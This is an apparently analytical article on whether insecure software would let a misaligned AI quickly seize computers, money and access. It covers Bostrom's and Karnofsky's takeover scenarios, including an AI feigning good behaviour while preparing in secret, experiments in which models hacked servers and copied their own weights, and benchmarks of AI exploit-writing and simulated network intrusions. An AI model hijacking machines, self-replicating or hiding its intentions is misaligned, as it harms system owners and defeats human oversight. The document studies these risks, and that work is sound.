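# Insecure software as a way for an AI to gain computers, money and access quickly

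## The argument that insecure software makes a fast takeover easier

Several arguments that artificial intelligence could end in catastrophe rely partly on insecure software. They concern a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Such an AI would need computers to run on, money and access to other people's systems. Anyone who can break into software can get all three, as criminals and intelligence services already do. Some writers on AI risk infer that an AI much better at hacking than people could do the same on a far larger scale, and too quickly for anyone to stop it.

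Attacks on software are common, so there is plenty of evidence about some parts of this inference. The evidence is indirect for the parts that involve a superhuman attacker, meaning a hypothetical AI that finds and uses flaws far better and faster than the best human teams.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or its set-up that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not intend. For example, a home router, the small computer that passes traffic between a household and the internet, would have a vulnerability if a programmer forgot to make its settings page check the password on one kind of request. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to take control of a system or its data, such as a short program that uses the missing password check to take over the router. When the router's maker learns of the problem, it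 publishes a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability.

If attackers exploit the flaw before the maker has released a fix, it is a zero-day. Once the flaw is public, it becomes an n-day, a known vulnerability that usually has a fix but is still present on machines that have not installed it. The owner in this example has not opened the settings page since the router arrived and never installs the patch, so the router stays vulnerable for as long as it is plugged in.

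Russian military intelligence, the GRU, has exploited this kind of neglect. In April 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) reported that the Justice Department, the FBI and foreign partners had disrupted a network of home and small-office routers that the GRU had hijacked. A group of hijacked devices that one operator controls is called a botnet. FOX 2 Detroit's *FBI offers urgent guidance on securing home routers* reported that the FBI advised owners to install the latest software and to replace routers that the maker no longer supports, because these may never get another patch. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, in *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), gives organisations similar advice about equipment at the boundary of their networks, starting with a list of what they own and when support for it ends. IBTimes UK's *NSA Warning* cites security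 experts who often blame poor upkeep more than the hardware.

Careful programmers can still write flawed code. *Thoughts on Superintelligence Security*, an essay by the creator of a widely used code library for digital contracts, defines a vulnerability as a mismatch between what the programmer meant and what the program does. One of its examples is The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum network. The developers meant to let investors withdraw their own shares, but had not considered that a single transaction could trigger the withdrawal step many times. In 2016 an attacker used that oversight to take about $50 million.

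Compute is the processing power and memory needed to train or run an AI model. Running a model is called inference. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough compute can run it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. An AI agent is a model connected to software tools so that it can carry out many steps towards a goal by itself. Stolen computers are worth more to an AI than to a human thief because the AI can run copies of itself on them, such as a thousand copies on a thousand suitable servers.

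### From spare hardware to stolen hardware

*Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) gives "computing overhang" as one reason control of the future might pass suddenly from people to machines. If computers keep getting cheaper before anyone finds the algorithms for general intelligence, a huge stock of cheap machines will be ready to run those algorithms when they arrive. AIs that spread across those machines could soon outnumber people. Muehlhauser and Bostrom add that almost any final goal gives an AI a reason to acquire resources. They do not mention hacking or explain how an AI would get to use hardware that belongs to somebody else. If the owners have to agree, AIs can spread only as fast as they can arrange contracts and payments, but insecure software lets them take over machines without the owners' agreement.

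Bostrom made that connection in chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* (2014), which lists hacking as one of six "cognitive superpowers". An AI could use hacking to steal hardware, money and infrastructure and to escape human control, according to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8*. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the AI first improves itself, then prepares in secret while pretending to behave well, and finally acts openly. Hacking would be most useful during the secret preparation.

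Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of world civilisation combined. For hacking, that means every security team, criminal group and intelligence agency together, with whatever AI tools they have. An AI at that level would outmatch the defenders it faced almost by definition. It is harder to say what a lesser attacker could do. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review the same guide quotes, doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. He points out that brain size grew much more before humans appeared than in the final step to humans, yet the earlier growth brought no comparable power. In the same way, an AI ten times better at finding flaws would not necessarily gain control of ten times as many machines.

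Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, disputed a different part of Bostrom's case, the explosive self-improvement. Bostrom's model is

dI/dt = O/R

where I is the system's intelligence, O is the effort that goes into improving it, and R is "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. If O rises in line with I while R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If R rises in line with I as well, the ratio settles towards a constant and growth is only linear. Benthall then asks what limits a system's ability to predict, and finds that better algorithms help only up to a point. After that the system needs faster hardware or better data, and how hard those are to get depends on its surroundings. Benthall concludes that worry about an intelligence explosion is misplaced. But the analysis also shows why security matters to the question. If hardware is the bottleneck, a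 world full of computers that a skilled attacker can take without paying keeps R low for longer. Once the easy machines run out, R climbs again.

Later versions of the argument did not require a superintelligence. Sotala (2018) argued in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* that an AI could be dangerous with only a few "crucial capabilities", such as cyberwarfare, and that how strong those capabilities must be depends on how good the world's defences are.

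In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky assumed an AI with roughly human abilities that takes 10^30 arithmetic operations to train and 10^14 per second to run. The computing power used to train it could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. It could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population.

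People could still switch off the servers, so Karnofsky's AIs need a "headquarters", property where they can operate safe from shutdown. Hacking could help in two situations. If companies already run AIs in huge numbers, the AIs could exploit holes in the companies' servers to fake the appearance of normal work. If there are few AIs, a single one could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit human helpers, earn money and rent more machines. In this second case, the AI steals only its first machines and gets most of the rest through ordinary commerce. Karnofsky offers little evidence that security is weak. He relies on a general impression, with footnotes to a list of breaches, a list of quotations and, half in jest, a web comic.

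Contributors to online forums on AI risk have argued that even an AI of human ability or somewhat below it could hijack computers, since people already do so for ordinary criminal purposes such as mining cryptocurrency. Poor security would then give a fairly weak AI an easy way to get more compute, which might turn a system its developers could manage into one they would have chosen not to launch. One proposal is to protect software developers' workstations before phones and personal data, though others reply that a breach of personal data can lead to a developer's workstation. The argument is weakest where it assumes that more compute makes an AI more capable. Extra machines let a model run in more copies or for longer, but making the model itself more capable generally takes better methods or further training, and hijacked computers may be badly suited to training.

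*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this scenario. The researchers gave one prompt to an open-weight model running on a server in Canada. It broke into a second server, copied its weights there and started a new copy, which attacked the next machine. The chain passed through three servers on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers had built the targets, each with a single easy flaw, no defences and a graphics processor large enough for the model.

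### Five premises

The writers above rely on different parts of a single argument, which has five premises:

1. Exploitable flaws are plentiful.
2. A more capable attacker finds and uses them faster.
3. Hijacked machines and accounts convert into compute, money and access that an AI can use.
4. The conversion outruns detection and response.
5. Repair does not close the gap first.

If all five are true, a misaligned AI that was a superhuman attacker could gain a great deal quickly and at little cost.

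Few people in computer security would dispute that software has many bugs. *The Coming AI Hackers*, an essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, says that modern applications generally contain hundreds if not thousands of them. Most bugs are harmless, though, so their number does not settle the first premise. The premise would be refuted only if much better tools searched software that people had already searched and found almost nothing an attacker could use. N-days would also have to be scarce, because an attacker who can get in through an old flaw does not need a new one.

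The second premise fails if attackers are limited by something other than skill. A more skilled attacker might mostly take the same neglected machines that any criminal can take today, and still be unable to break into well-maintained ones. Early results suggest otherwise, at least for finding flaws. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) reports that seven teams in a US government contest found 54 new flaws in four hours of computing. But an attacker who has found a flaw may still have to get past several other barriers.

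The third premise depends more on what is stolen than on the break-in itself. A hijacked router gives an attacker a foothold and helps hide where an attack comes from, but it cannot run a large model. Fully refuting the premise would require showing that stolen machines are too weak or too scattered for inference, that stolen money cannot buy useful amounts of compute, and that stolen accounts stop working before they yield anything. If only one of these were true, the other two routes would remain open. The first point is addressed by *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), which describes a self-spreading program that ran open-weight models on the machines it had taken over, so each new infection cost its operator nothing extra. The program worked on a test network, but Air and colleagues note that few servers on the open internet have suitable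 graphics processors.

The fourth premise depends on whether an intruder can gain something lasting before defenders detect it. In the experiments of Air and colleagues, each act of copying took 30 to 60 minutes, while they give the median time for a company to detect an intruder as 10 days. This comparison favours the attacker, because the copying happened in a laboratory where nobody was looking for intruders. In a real case from 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and stayed for three days before anyone discovered and ejected them, as Cyber Magazine (2026) reported. It would count heavily against the premise if defenders regularly detected intruders before they gained anything lasting, or if AI systems were effectively confined from the start. Joshua Saxe said in an interview with ChinaTalk, *cyber apocalypse now*,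 that known practices such as better sandboxing, which restricts what a model can reach, would have stopped the year's incidents, though he limited that judgement to the AI systems of the time.

To repair a flaw, somebody has to find it and write a patch, and then the owner has to install the patch. The fifth premise holds if either step is too slow. AI could greatly speed up the first step and still leave the router in the example unpatched. The premise would be false if both steps outpaced attackers, so that few open flaws remained by the time a superhuman attacker existed. The security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, think AI can help both attackers and defenders. In a statement quoted in The Guardian's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), they warn that assumptions about risk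 can go out of date in months, and they recommend using AI to find vulnerabilities earlier and respond faster. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, is more pessimistic and thinks better cybersecurity is unlikely to be enough.

### Speed, ease and the rest of a takeover

The conclusion is only that insecure software makes a takeover faster and easier, because an AI could also gain resources without breaking into anything. It could earn money and rent servers, or persuade people to act for it. Its developers might give it resources themselves. Sotala lists competitive pressure, criminal aims, ethical conviction and confidence in the system's safety among the reasons they might let an AI run free. Perfectly secure software would not prevent any of this. But these routes tend to be slower than theft, and they involve customers, landlords, banks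 and colleagues who might ask questions, most of whom theft avoids. If one of the five premises were false, people would therefore have more time and more chances to notice a misaligned AI, but it would still be dangerous.

Having resources is also not the same as having control. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz 2017), which reconstructs the central argument of Bostrom's book, states the relevant premise strongly, saying that a superintelligence has the means to bring any resources on earth, including humans, under its control. An AI with a million hijacked computers is far from that. Karnofsky also treats servers as a beginning, after which the AIs still need a safe headquarters, human allies, and either weapons of their own or control over everyone else's.

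An AI might do great harm well short of that point. Sotala distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage, enough for complete world domination, from a major one, enough to cause a catastrophe that kills ten million people or more. An AI has a reason to wait for a decisive advantage only if waiting is safe. If it expects its developers to shut it down, or a rival system to act first, it may do better to act early with whatever it has taken, even if its chances are slim.

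## How many exploitable flaws there are and what they cost

Programmers leave an estimated 3 to 20 bugs in every 1,000 lines of code, or a tenth to a hundredth as many after thorough review, according to *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the US research institute RAND. At those rates, a thoroughly reviewed program of a million lines would still have 30 to 2,000 bugs. The first premise, that exploitable flaws are plentiful, depends on how many of these bugs an attacker can turn into a working exploit, and at what cost.

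### From mistake to working exploit

If a program crashes when it opens a malformed picture, it has a flaw, but the crash alone lets an attacker do little more than disrupt the program. An exploit developer then looks for a primitive, which is a dependable way to use the flaw for something like writing chosen data to a chosen place in memory. The primitive has to work on real devices, which run different versions and have protections such as shuffling the layout of memory. On a well-defended system, even a working exploit may reach only a sealed-off sandbox, and the attacker needs further flaws to escape it. A series of exploits that leads from first contact to control is called a chain.

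An attempt can fail at any of these stages. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) points out that a crash may yield no primitive, and that an exploit that works on a test machine may fail against a hardened target. Ablon and Bogart add that some flaws go unused because nothing an outsider controls can reach the faulty code, or because another part of the system blocks the attack. Researchers also told them that some flaws go unused because nobody needs them.

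The number of flaws an attacker needs varies widely. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's yearly review of zero-days, describes an attack on Android phones that chained three flaws, in the Chrome browser, the software for the graphics chip and the core of the operating system. Attackers needed only one flaw on Samsung phones, where a system service scanned stored pictures without sandboxing the code that read them. A doctored image received over WhatsApp could therefore expose every photo and video on the phone. Charrier and colleagues call that flaw powerful and "quite shallow", and researchers have since found several others in the same component.

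A flaw can also be useless to an attacker until they have another one to combine it with. One exploit for SonicWall's remote-access equipment got in through two flaws that SonicWall had already fixed, then used a zero-day to take full control. An outsider could not have used the zero-day alone, because only someone already running code on the device could reach it.

### One disclosed flaw in 431

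Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. Of the 90, 43 were in business software and equipment, and 21 of those were in security and networking products. Where Google could identify the attackers, companies that sell spyware to governments accounted for more cases than state espionage groups did, for the first time, while criminal groups accounted for only nine.

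Attackers exploit few of the flaws that become public. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) summarises newer figures that Google published on 30 September 2026. Monthly new entries in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Over those eight months Google saw attackers exploit 141 flaws, including both zero-days and n-days, or about one in every 431 disclosed. This count includes only the cases that somebody noticed. Charrier and colleagues warn that routers and similar equipment mostly cannot run the software that detects intruders, so the true number is probably higher.

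Low risk may explain why attackers ignored many flaws, but they also left most high-risk flaws alone. Google rated 69% of the flaws that it did not attribute to AI discovery as low risk. According to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026), monthly high-risk disclosures rose from 131 in January to 350 in August. Attackers exploited 75 high-risk flaws in that period. If the monthly totals in between fell within that range, attackers exploited between 3% and 7% of the high-risk flaws disclosed.

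Attackers may already have more flaws than they need. The essay *Vulnerabilities and exploits where are we headed* compares about 4,000 vulnerabilities rated critical in 2025 with the roughly 240 that CISA added that year to its list of exploited ones. It attributes most of this 17-fold gap to attackers' lack of time. This assumes that flaws rated critical are good to exploit, which is often untrue. Attackers also don't need an exploit if they have a working password. Pesoli and colleagues cite a report by the telecoms company Verizon in which intruders got in through a vulnerability in 20% of breaches and through misused login details in 22%.

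Both explanations are probably partly right, but the 2026 figures somewhat support the second. Exploited flaws rose from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in 2026. Google's researchers think most of the growth came from n-days, possibly because AI tools make it easier to turn a published fix into an exploit. If so, attackers had been short of labour, and used more flaws once AI could do some of the work. Zero-day exploitation rose less, from 8 to 11 a month. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) notes that it jumped to 22 in August, but a single month's figure may reflect one busy group of attackers.

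How much a superhuman attacker could gain from unused flaws depends heavily on why they are unused. If they are useless, extra skill would add little to what criminals can do today. If people have lacked the time to exploit them, an AI that could run thousands of copies of itself might exploit a large share of them at once.

### The market for zero-days

Independent researchers and specialist firms sell zero-days, and the main buyers at the top of the market are governments, their contractors and makers of spyware. Brokers often arrange the sales. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) reports that two former brokers put their commission at about 15% to 17%. The NSA had $25.1 million to spend on vulnerabilities in 2013, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation of about 150 prices from court records, leaks and press reports.

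A few brokers publish what they will pay. 9to5Mac reproduced the 2024 price list of Crowdfense, a broker in Dubai, and ForkLog later gave the same maximum prices for iPhone and Android exploits. SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* reported that Crowdfense's highest offer was up to $9 million, for an exploit that arrives by text message and works without the victim tapping anything. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, has advertised up to $20 million for attacks on phones. It also bids for flaws in Windows, servers and routers, according to *Inside the story of the US defense contractor who leaked hacking tools*, but public prices for these are scarce. One seller on an online forum asked $30,000 for an exploit against FortiOS, the software that runs a common brand of firewall.

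Bug bounties are the legal alternative, in which a software maker or security company pays people to report flaws so that they can be fixed. Pesoli and colleagues note that Google paid more than $17 million in bounties in 2025, over 40% more than the year before. Apple offered $2 million for an exploit that needs no action by the victim (Schneier on Security, *Apple’s Bug Bounty Program*, 2025), but d'Antoine's *Introducing the Half-Day* (2026) says it has since announced a pause in its programme. Wordfence (2026) pays smaller bounties for flaws in WordPress software, which runs many websites.

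| Target | Price | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | $5–7 million | Crowdfense offer |
| Android phone | up to $5 million | Crowdfense offer |
| WhatsApp or iMessage | $3–5 million | Crowdfense offer |
| Safari browser | up to $3.5 million | Crowdfense offer |
| Chrome browser | up to $3 million | Crowdfense offer |
| Apple device, no action by the victim | $2 million | Apple bounty, 2025 |
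| FortiOS firewall software | $30,000 | asking price on a forum |
| WordPress software | $206 on average, $4,914 at most | Wordfence bounties, April 2026 |

Brokers pay for a working exploit that nobody else has, while a bounty usually pays for enough evidence to let the maker fix the flaw. Advertised prices are a poor guide to what sellers receive. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* estimates that brokers have paid 30% to 70% of their advertised maximum. Some sellers charge more than the advertised prices, though. In *RAND Zero Days Thousands of Nights*, blkstone (2017) quotes a firm that told RAND its prices were three to five times those of the broker Zerodium. In one well-documented sale, the FBI paid the firm Azimuth Security $900,000 in 2016 for a way into a locked iPhone.

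### Exploits stolen from their maker

Azimuth later became part of Trenchant, a division of the US defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant sells exploits only to the US government and its allies. Peter Williams, who became Trenchant's general manager, stole at least eight of its tools over three years and sold them to Operation Zero. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* describes the case in detail from court records.

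Williams first contacted the broker in April 2022 and agreed on a price of about $240,000 for one exploit. A later contract promised $2 million for a single tool. The contracts typically provided for one payment once the buyer confirmed that the code worked, and more if it kept working. In total, they promised him more than $4 million, an average of about half a million dollars per tool, and he received at least $1.3 million.

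Trenchant kept its code on a network with no connection to the internet. Williams copied the tools to a portable drive in the company's Washington and Sydney offices, then moved them to his own computer. When Trenchant learned in October 2024 that a foreign broker had a component of one of its products, it put Williams in charge of the internal investigation. He signed another contract, for $500,000, in June 2025, days before he met the FBI to discuss the thefts. In February 2026 a court sentenced him to seven years and three months in prison.

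Operation Zero then sold the stolen tools to at least one other unauthorised user, according to a US Treasury announcement quoted in MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*. Williams found that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold.

An attacker can therefore get zero-days without finding them. An AI with money could try to buy exploits, and one with an insider's help could try to steal them. Buying might be hard at the top of the market. Ellis reports that Mark Dowd's former company accepted new customers only if existing customers it trusted vouched for them. Operation Zero was less selective, at least about its suppliers, since it bought from a man using a false name. But eight tools in three years is not many, and any of them could stop working when the maker of the targeted software changed it.

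Stolen documents can also help an attacker find new flaws. Charrier and colleagues describe spies linked to China who broke into technology companies in 2025 and took intellectual property, possibly including source code. If they got the code, they could search it for flaws and use those to attack the companies' customers.

### How long a secret flaw lasts

The best data on the lifespan of zero-days are old. Ablon and Bogart obtained records of 207 exploits from between 2002 and 2016 from an anonymous research group, some of whose members had worked for governments. Once the group had found a flaw worth exploiting, it took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit. Almost a third of the exploits took a week or less, and a tenth took more than 90 days.

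The exploits then lasted 6.9 years on average before the flaw became publicly known. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and a quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. In a typical year, other people found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the group's stockpile. Over the whole 14 years, they found and disclosed 40%. The type of flaw and the kind of system it affected made no clear difference to how long an exploit lasted, though the sample may have been too small to show one.

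The 5.7% covers only flaws that somebody made public. It misses any flaw that a rival attacker also found but kept quiet about, so the real chance of a second discovery was probably higher. Exploits that the group bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average. Ellis thinks the RAND figures almost certainly overstate how long a zero-day lasts in 2026. D'Antoine, who runs an exploit research firm, proposes calling a zero-day a "half-day" if AI models examine the software so closely that somebody else will probably find the flaw soon. Neither Ellis nor D'Antoine gives newer measurements.

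Tierney, Wilson and colleagues, in *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, estimated how long flaws in different kinds of product had been open to exploitation, counting from the last major release before discovery to the patch. The averages were longest for business IT infrastructure, at 1,115 days, and for home routers and similar devices, at 1,078 days. Phone makers issued minor updates every 20 days on average, compared with every 178 days for makers of industrial control systems. Exploits expire, so users have to keep replacing them. Tierney and colleagues estimated that keeping at least five cyber weapons working for the Marines would cost $125 million to $375 million over five years, which for five weapons is $5 million to $15 million per weapon per year.

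### Dense or sparse flaws

Ablon and Bogart give two possible reasons why people so rarely found the same flaw. Flaws may be dense, or so numerous that two searchers seldom find the same one. Each flaw may also be so hard to find that few people ever find it. Both could be true.

How much good it does to fix a flaw depends on the answer. Suppose that a program contains N exploitable flaws and an attacker secretly holds A of them. If defenders find and fix D flaws, independently of what the attacker holds, the attacker loses on average

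A × D/N

flaws. Take an attacker with 10 flaws and defenders who fix 50. If the program has 1,000 flaws, the attacker loses half a flaw on average and can look for replacements among the 950 that remain. If it has only 60, the attacker loses about eight, and there are just 10 left in the whole program. The same amount of repair achieves almost nothing in the first case and nearly disarms the attacker in the second.

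Defenders can also win when flaws are dense, if they fix nearly all of them. *Vulnerabilities and exploits where are we headed* argues that people have searched only a small part of the world's software, and that AI makes it possible to search nearly all of it. The paper's best guess is that Anthropic's model Mythos Preview, together with earlier tools, found 70% to 80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. It adds that attackers and defenders who use the same model on the same code would probably find many of the same flaws. Repairs would then remove more of the attacker's flaws than the formula predicts.

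AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, a blog post by a security vendor, argues that the supply does not run out in this way, because each better tool exposes flaws that earlier tools could not find. One of its examples is OpenSSL, an encryption library used by millions of websites, where people are still finding new flaws after a decade of automated testing. On this view, N in the formula depends on who is searching. This would matter most against a superhuman attacker, because defenders with weaker tools could fix every flaw they were able to find and still leave many that the attacker could use.

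Firefox's recent record suggests that flaws were still dense in at least one heavily tested program. Pesoli and colleagues report that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in the browser in April 2026 alone, after AI models were added to the search. It is too early to say whether later searches will find far fewer. The number of bugs is also weak evidence of how many an attacker could have turned into a working exploit chain.

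The density of exploitable flaws probably varies between products. Charrier and colleagues found that network equipment still has basic flaws, such as failing to check user input. By contrast, browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days exploited in 2025. In the cases Google analysed, attackers escaped the browser's sandbox through flaws in the operating system or hardware, because none had a general way through the sandbox itself. Usable flaws in the sandbox may therefore have become rare. But Charrier and colleagues also think attackers have become better at hiding, which would make browser attacks look rarer than they are.

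### What prices measure

It is tempting to infer from a price of several million dollars that few flaws are left. Pesoli and colleagues warn against reading prices so simply. They write the price of a security product, such as a bug report or an exploit, as

P = f(U, S, X, R, A)

where U is its usefulness to the buyer, S its scarcity, X exclusivity and other conditions of use, R legal risk and A the available alternatives. They do not specify the function f, so the formula is mainly a reminder of what goes into a price. The number of flaws enters only through scarcity, and skilled people may be scarce even where flaws are not.

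Ablon and Bogart conclude that an exploit's price depends less on labour than on its value to buyers and the lack of supply. An iPhone exploit sells for many times what even a very well-paid developer would earn in 22 days. Part of the difference pays for finding the flaw, which the 22 days don't include, and for failed attempts. The price is also higher because few people can do the work and governments are willing to pay for exclusive use of the exploit.

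Top prices have risen sharply, from $100,000 to $250,000 for an iPhone exploit in a 2012 Forbes price chart to as much as $7 million on Crowdfense's list. Usable flaws may have become rarer, but exploits also have to chain more flaws together, and ForkLog cites richer brokers and faster updates that shorten an exploit's life. In 2019 Zerodium offered more for an Android exploit than for an iPhone one for the first time. CERT-EU (2019), the security team of the EU's institutions, thought this might be because Android's security had improved. A high price is therefore a reasonable sign that a target is hard for people to attack today, but weaker evidence of how many flaws it contains.

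If phone exploits are expensive because of the skilled work they require, a superhuman attacker could do that work itself, and an exploit that sells for $7 million might cost it little more than the computing time to develop. If they are expensive because usable flaws are scarce, the attacker could search for a long time and find few. There isn't enough evidence to tell which is true for current phones and browsers. It is much clearer that usable flaws in ordinary websites, network equipment and neglected routers are already plentiful and cheap for human attackers.

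## What AI systems can already find and exploit

AI systems can already do some of the skilled work that makes exploits expensive. The second premise is that a more capable attacker finds and uses flaws faster. Researchers can test this by giving successive AI models the same targets and comparing the results.

AI hacking involves three abilities that are often discussed as if they were one. The first is finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it. The second is running a whole intrusion, which also requires getting into a network, collecting passwords, moving from machine to machine and reaching something valuable. The third is doing all of that without alerting anyone. Researchers have measured exploit writing in detail and intrusions in part, but they have hardly measured stealth.

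### Finding flaws and writing exploits

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that it released only to selected partners for defensive work. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, asked it to write exploits for flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, the code inside web pages. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times.

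Mythos Preview made one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects. It caused 595 lesser crashes and a handful of more serious ones, and it took full control of ten fully patched programs. That success rate is low, but attempts are cheap. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The worst was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely.

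Mythos Preview did not turn every flaw it found into a working exploit. It found a 16-year-old mistake in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, but Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to exploit. It also found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart, but failed to write a working exploit for it.

Two academic benchmarks measure exploit writing more systematically, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Mythos Preview's results on both. One of them, ExploitBench, gives the model 41 old flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, along with the patch for each. With six tries per flaw, Mythos Preview ran code of its own choosing for 21 of the flaws. No other model did so for any flaw with the same tools. In a real browser, this would give an attacker control of roughly one tab, not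 the whole computer.

ExploitGym is larger, with 898 old flaws and a limit of two hours for each. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them (17%), while Opus 4.6 exploited 15. The researchers had switched off standard protections, so the rate on ordinary systems would probably be lower, although more time might raise it. Anthropic simulated 12 recent thefts from smart contracts, which are programs that hold money on a blockchain. Mythos Preview exploited every flaw and took $35 million in simulated funds.

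A patch makes it easier to write an exploit, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new and see what was wrong. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, gave Mythos Preview 18 Firefox patches. The model wrote its first working exploit in just under an hour and eight in about 12 hours. Mozilla publishes Firefox fixes in its source code before it sends them to users, so the first exploit would have been ready 18 days before users got the patched version.

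Windows was harder because Microsoft does not publish the source code. Mythos Preview still turned eight of 21 patches into exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The attempts cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 per exploit. Microsoft's service for updating company computers takes about seven days to offer a patch to 90% of them. Mythos Preview finished all eight exploits before any of those computers would have received the update.

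These experiments covered only part of an attack. The Firefox exploits worked against the JavaScript engine by itself, not the whole browser, and the Windows exploits are useful only to someone who already has an account on the machine. Xiao and colleagues did not test how well the model could choose targets, deliver an exploit or avoid detection.

Attackers leave most disclosed flaws unused, and the Windows results also fit the view that many go unused because exploiting them takes too much expert time. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and used at least one to gain full control. But triggering a flaw only crashes the machine, and most of the 13 may be of little use to an attacker.

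### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can carry out whole intrusions into simulated networks called "cyber ranges". One of these, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines. The model starts without any passwords and must complete 32 steps to reach a protected database, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

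AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts. That version was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. By July, two later models, Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, were completing nearly all of The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

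Neither range had defenders, and the models faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* studied models from 2025 by giving AI tools to only half the participants. The tools generally made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a whole attack.

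*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper behind the two ranges, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It finds that each tenfold increase in the computing power a model uses during an attack adds about the same amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker with a lot of stolen computing power could therefore get further with the same model, but the amount needed for each further gain would rise steeply.

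AISI also estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take an expert. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend by so much that AISI's tasks were too easy to measure them properly. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks, which take an expert 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt.

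AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, and published the first results on 1 December 2026. The range simulates a company that does sensitive research, with encrypted internal traffic and a separate workstation for administrators. The model has to gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI did not deliberately build in a route to that goal. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design and found no complete route.

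Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 runs, and the slightly older GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the simulation.

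Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router let the models reach internal servers from the start, though without passwords. The runs therefore tested what an intruder can do inside a network more than how it gets in. AISI had also turned off a Windows protection for stored passwords, and the machines lacked the latest patches. Each machine ran automated protection software, but no person or AI was watching for intruders.

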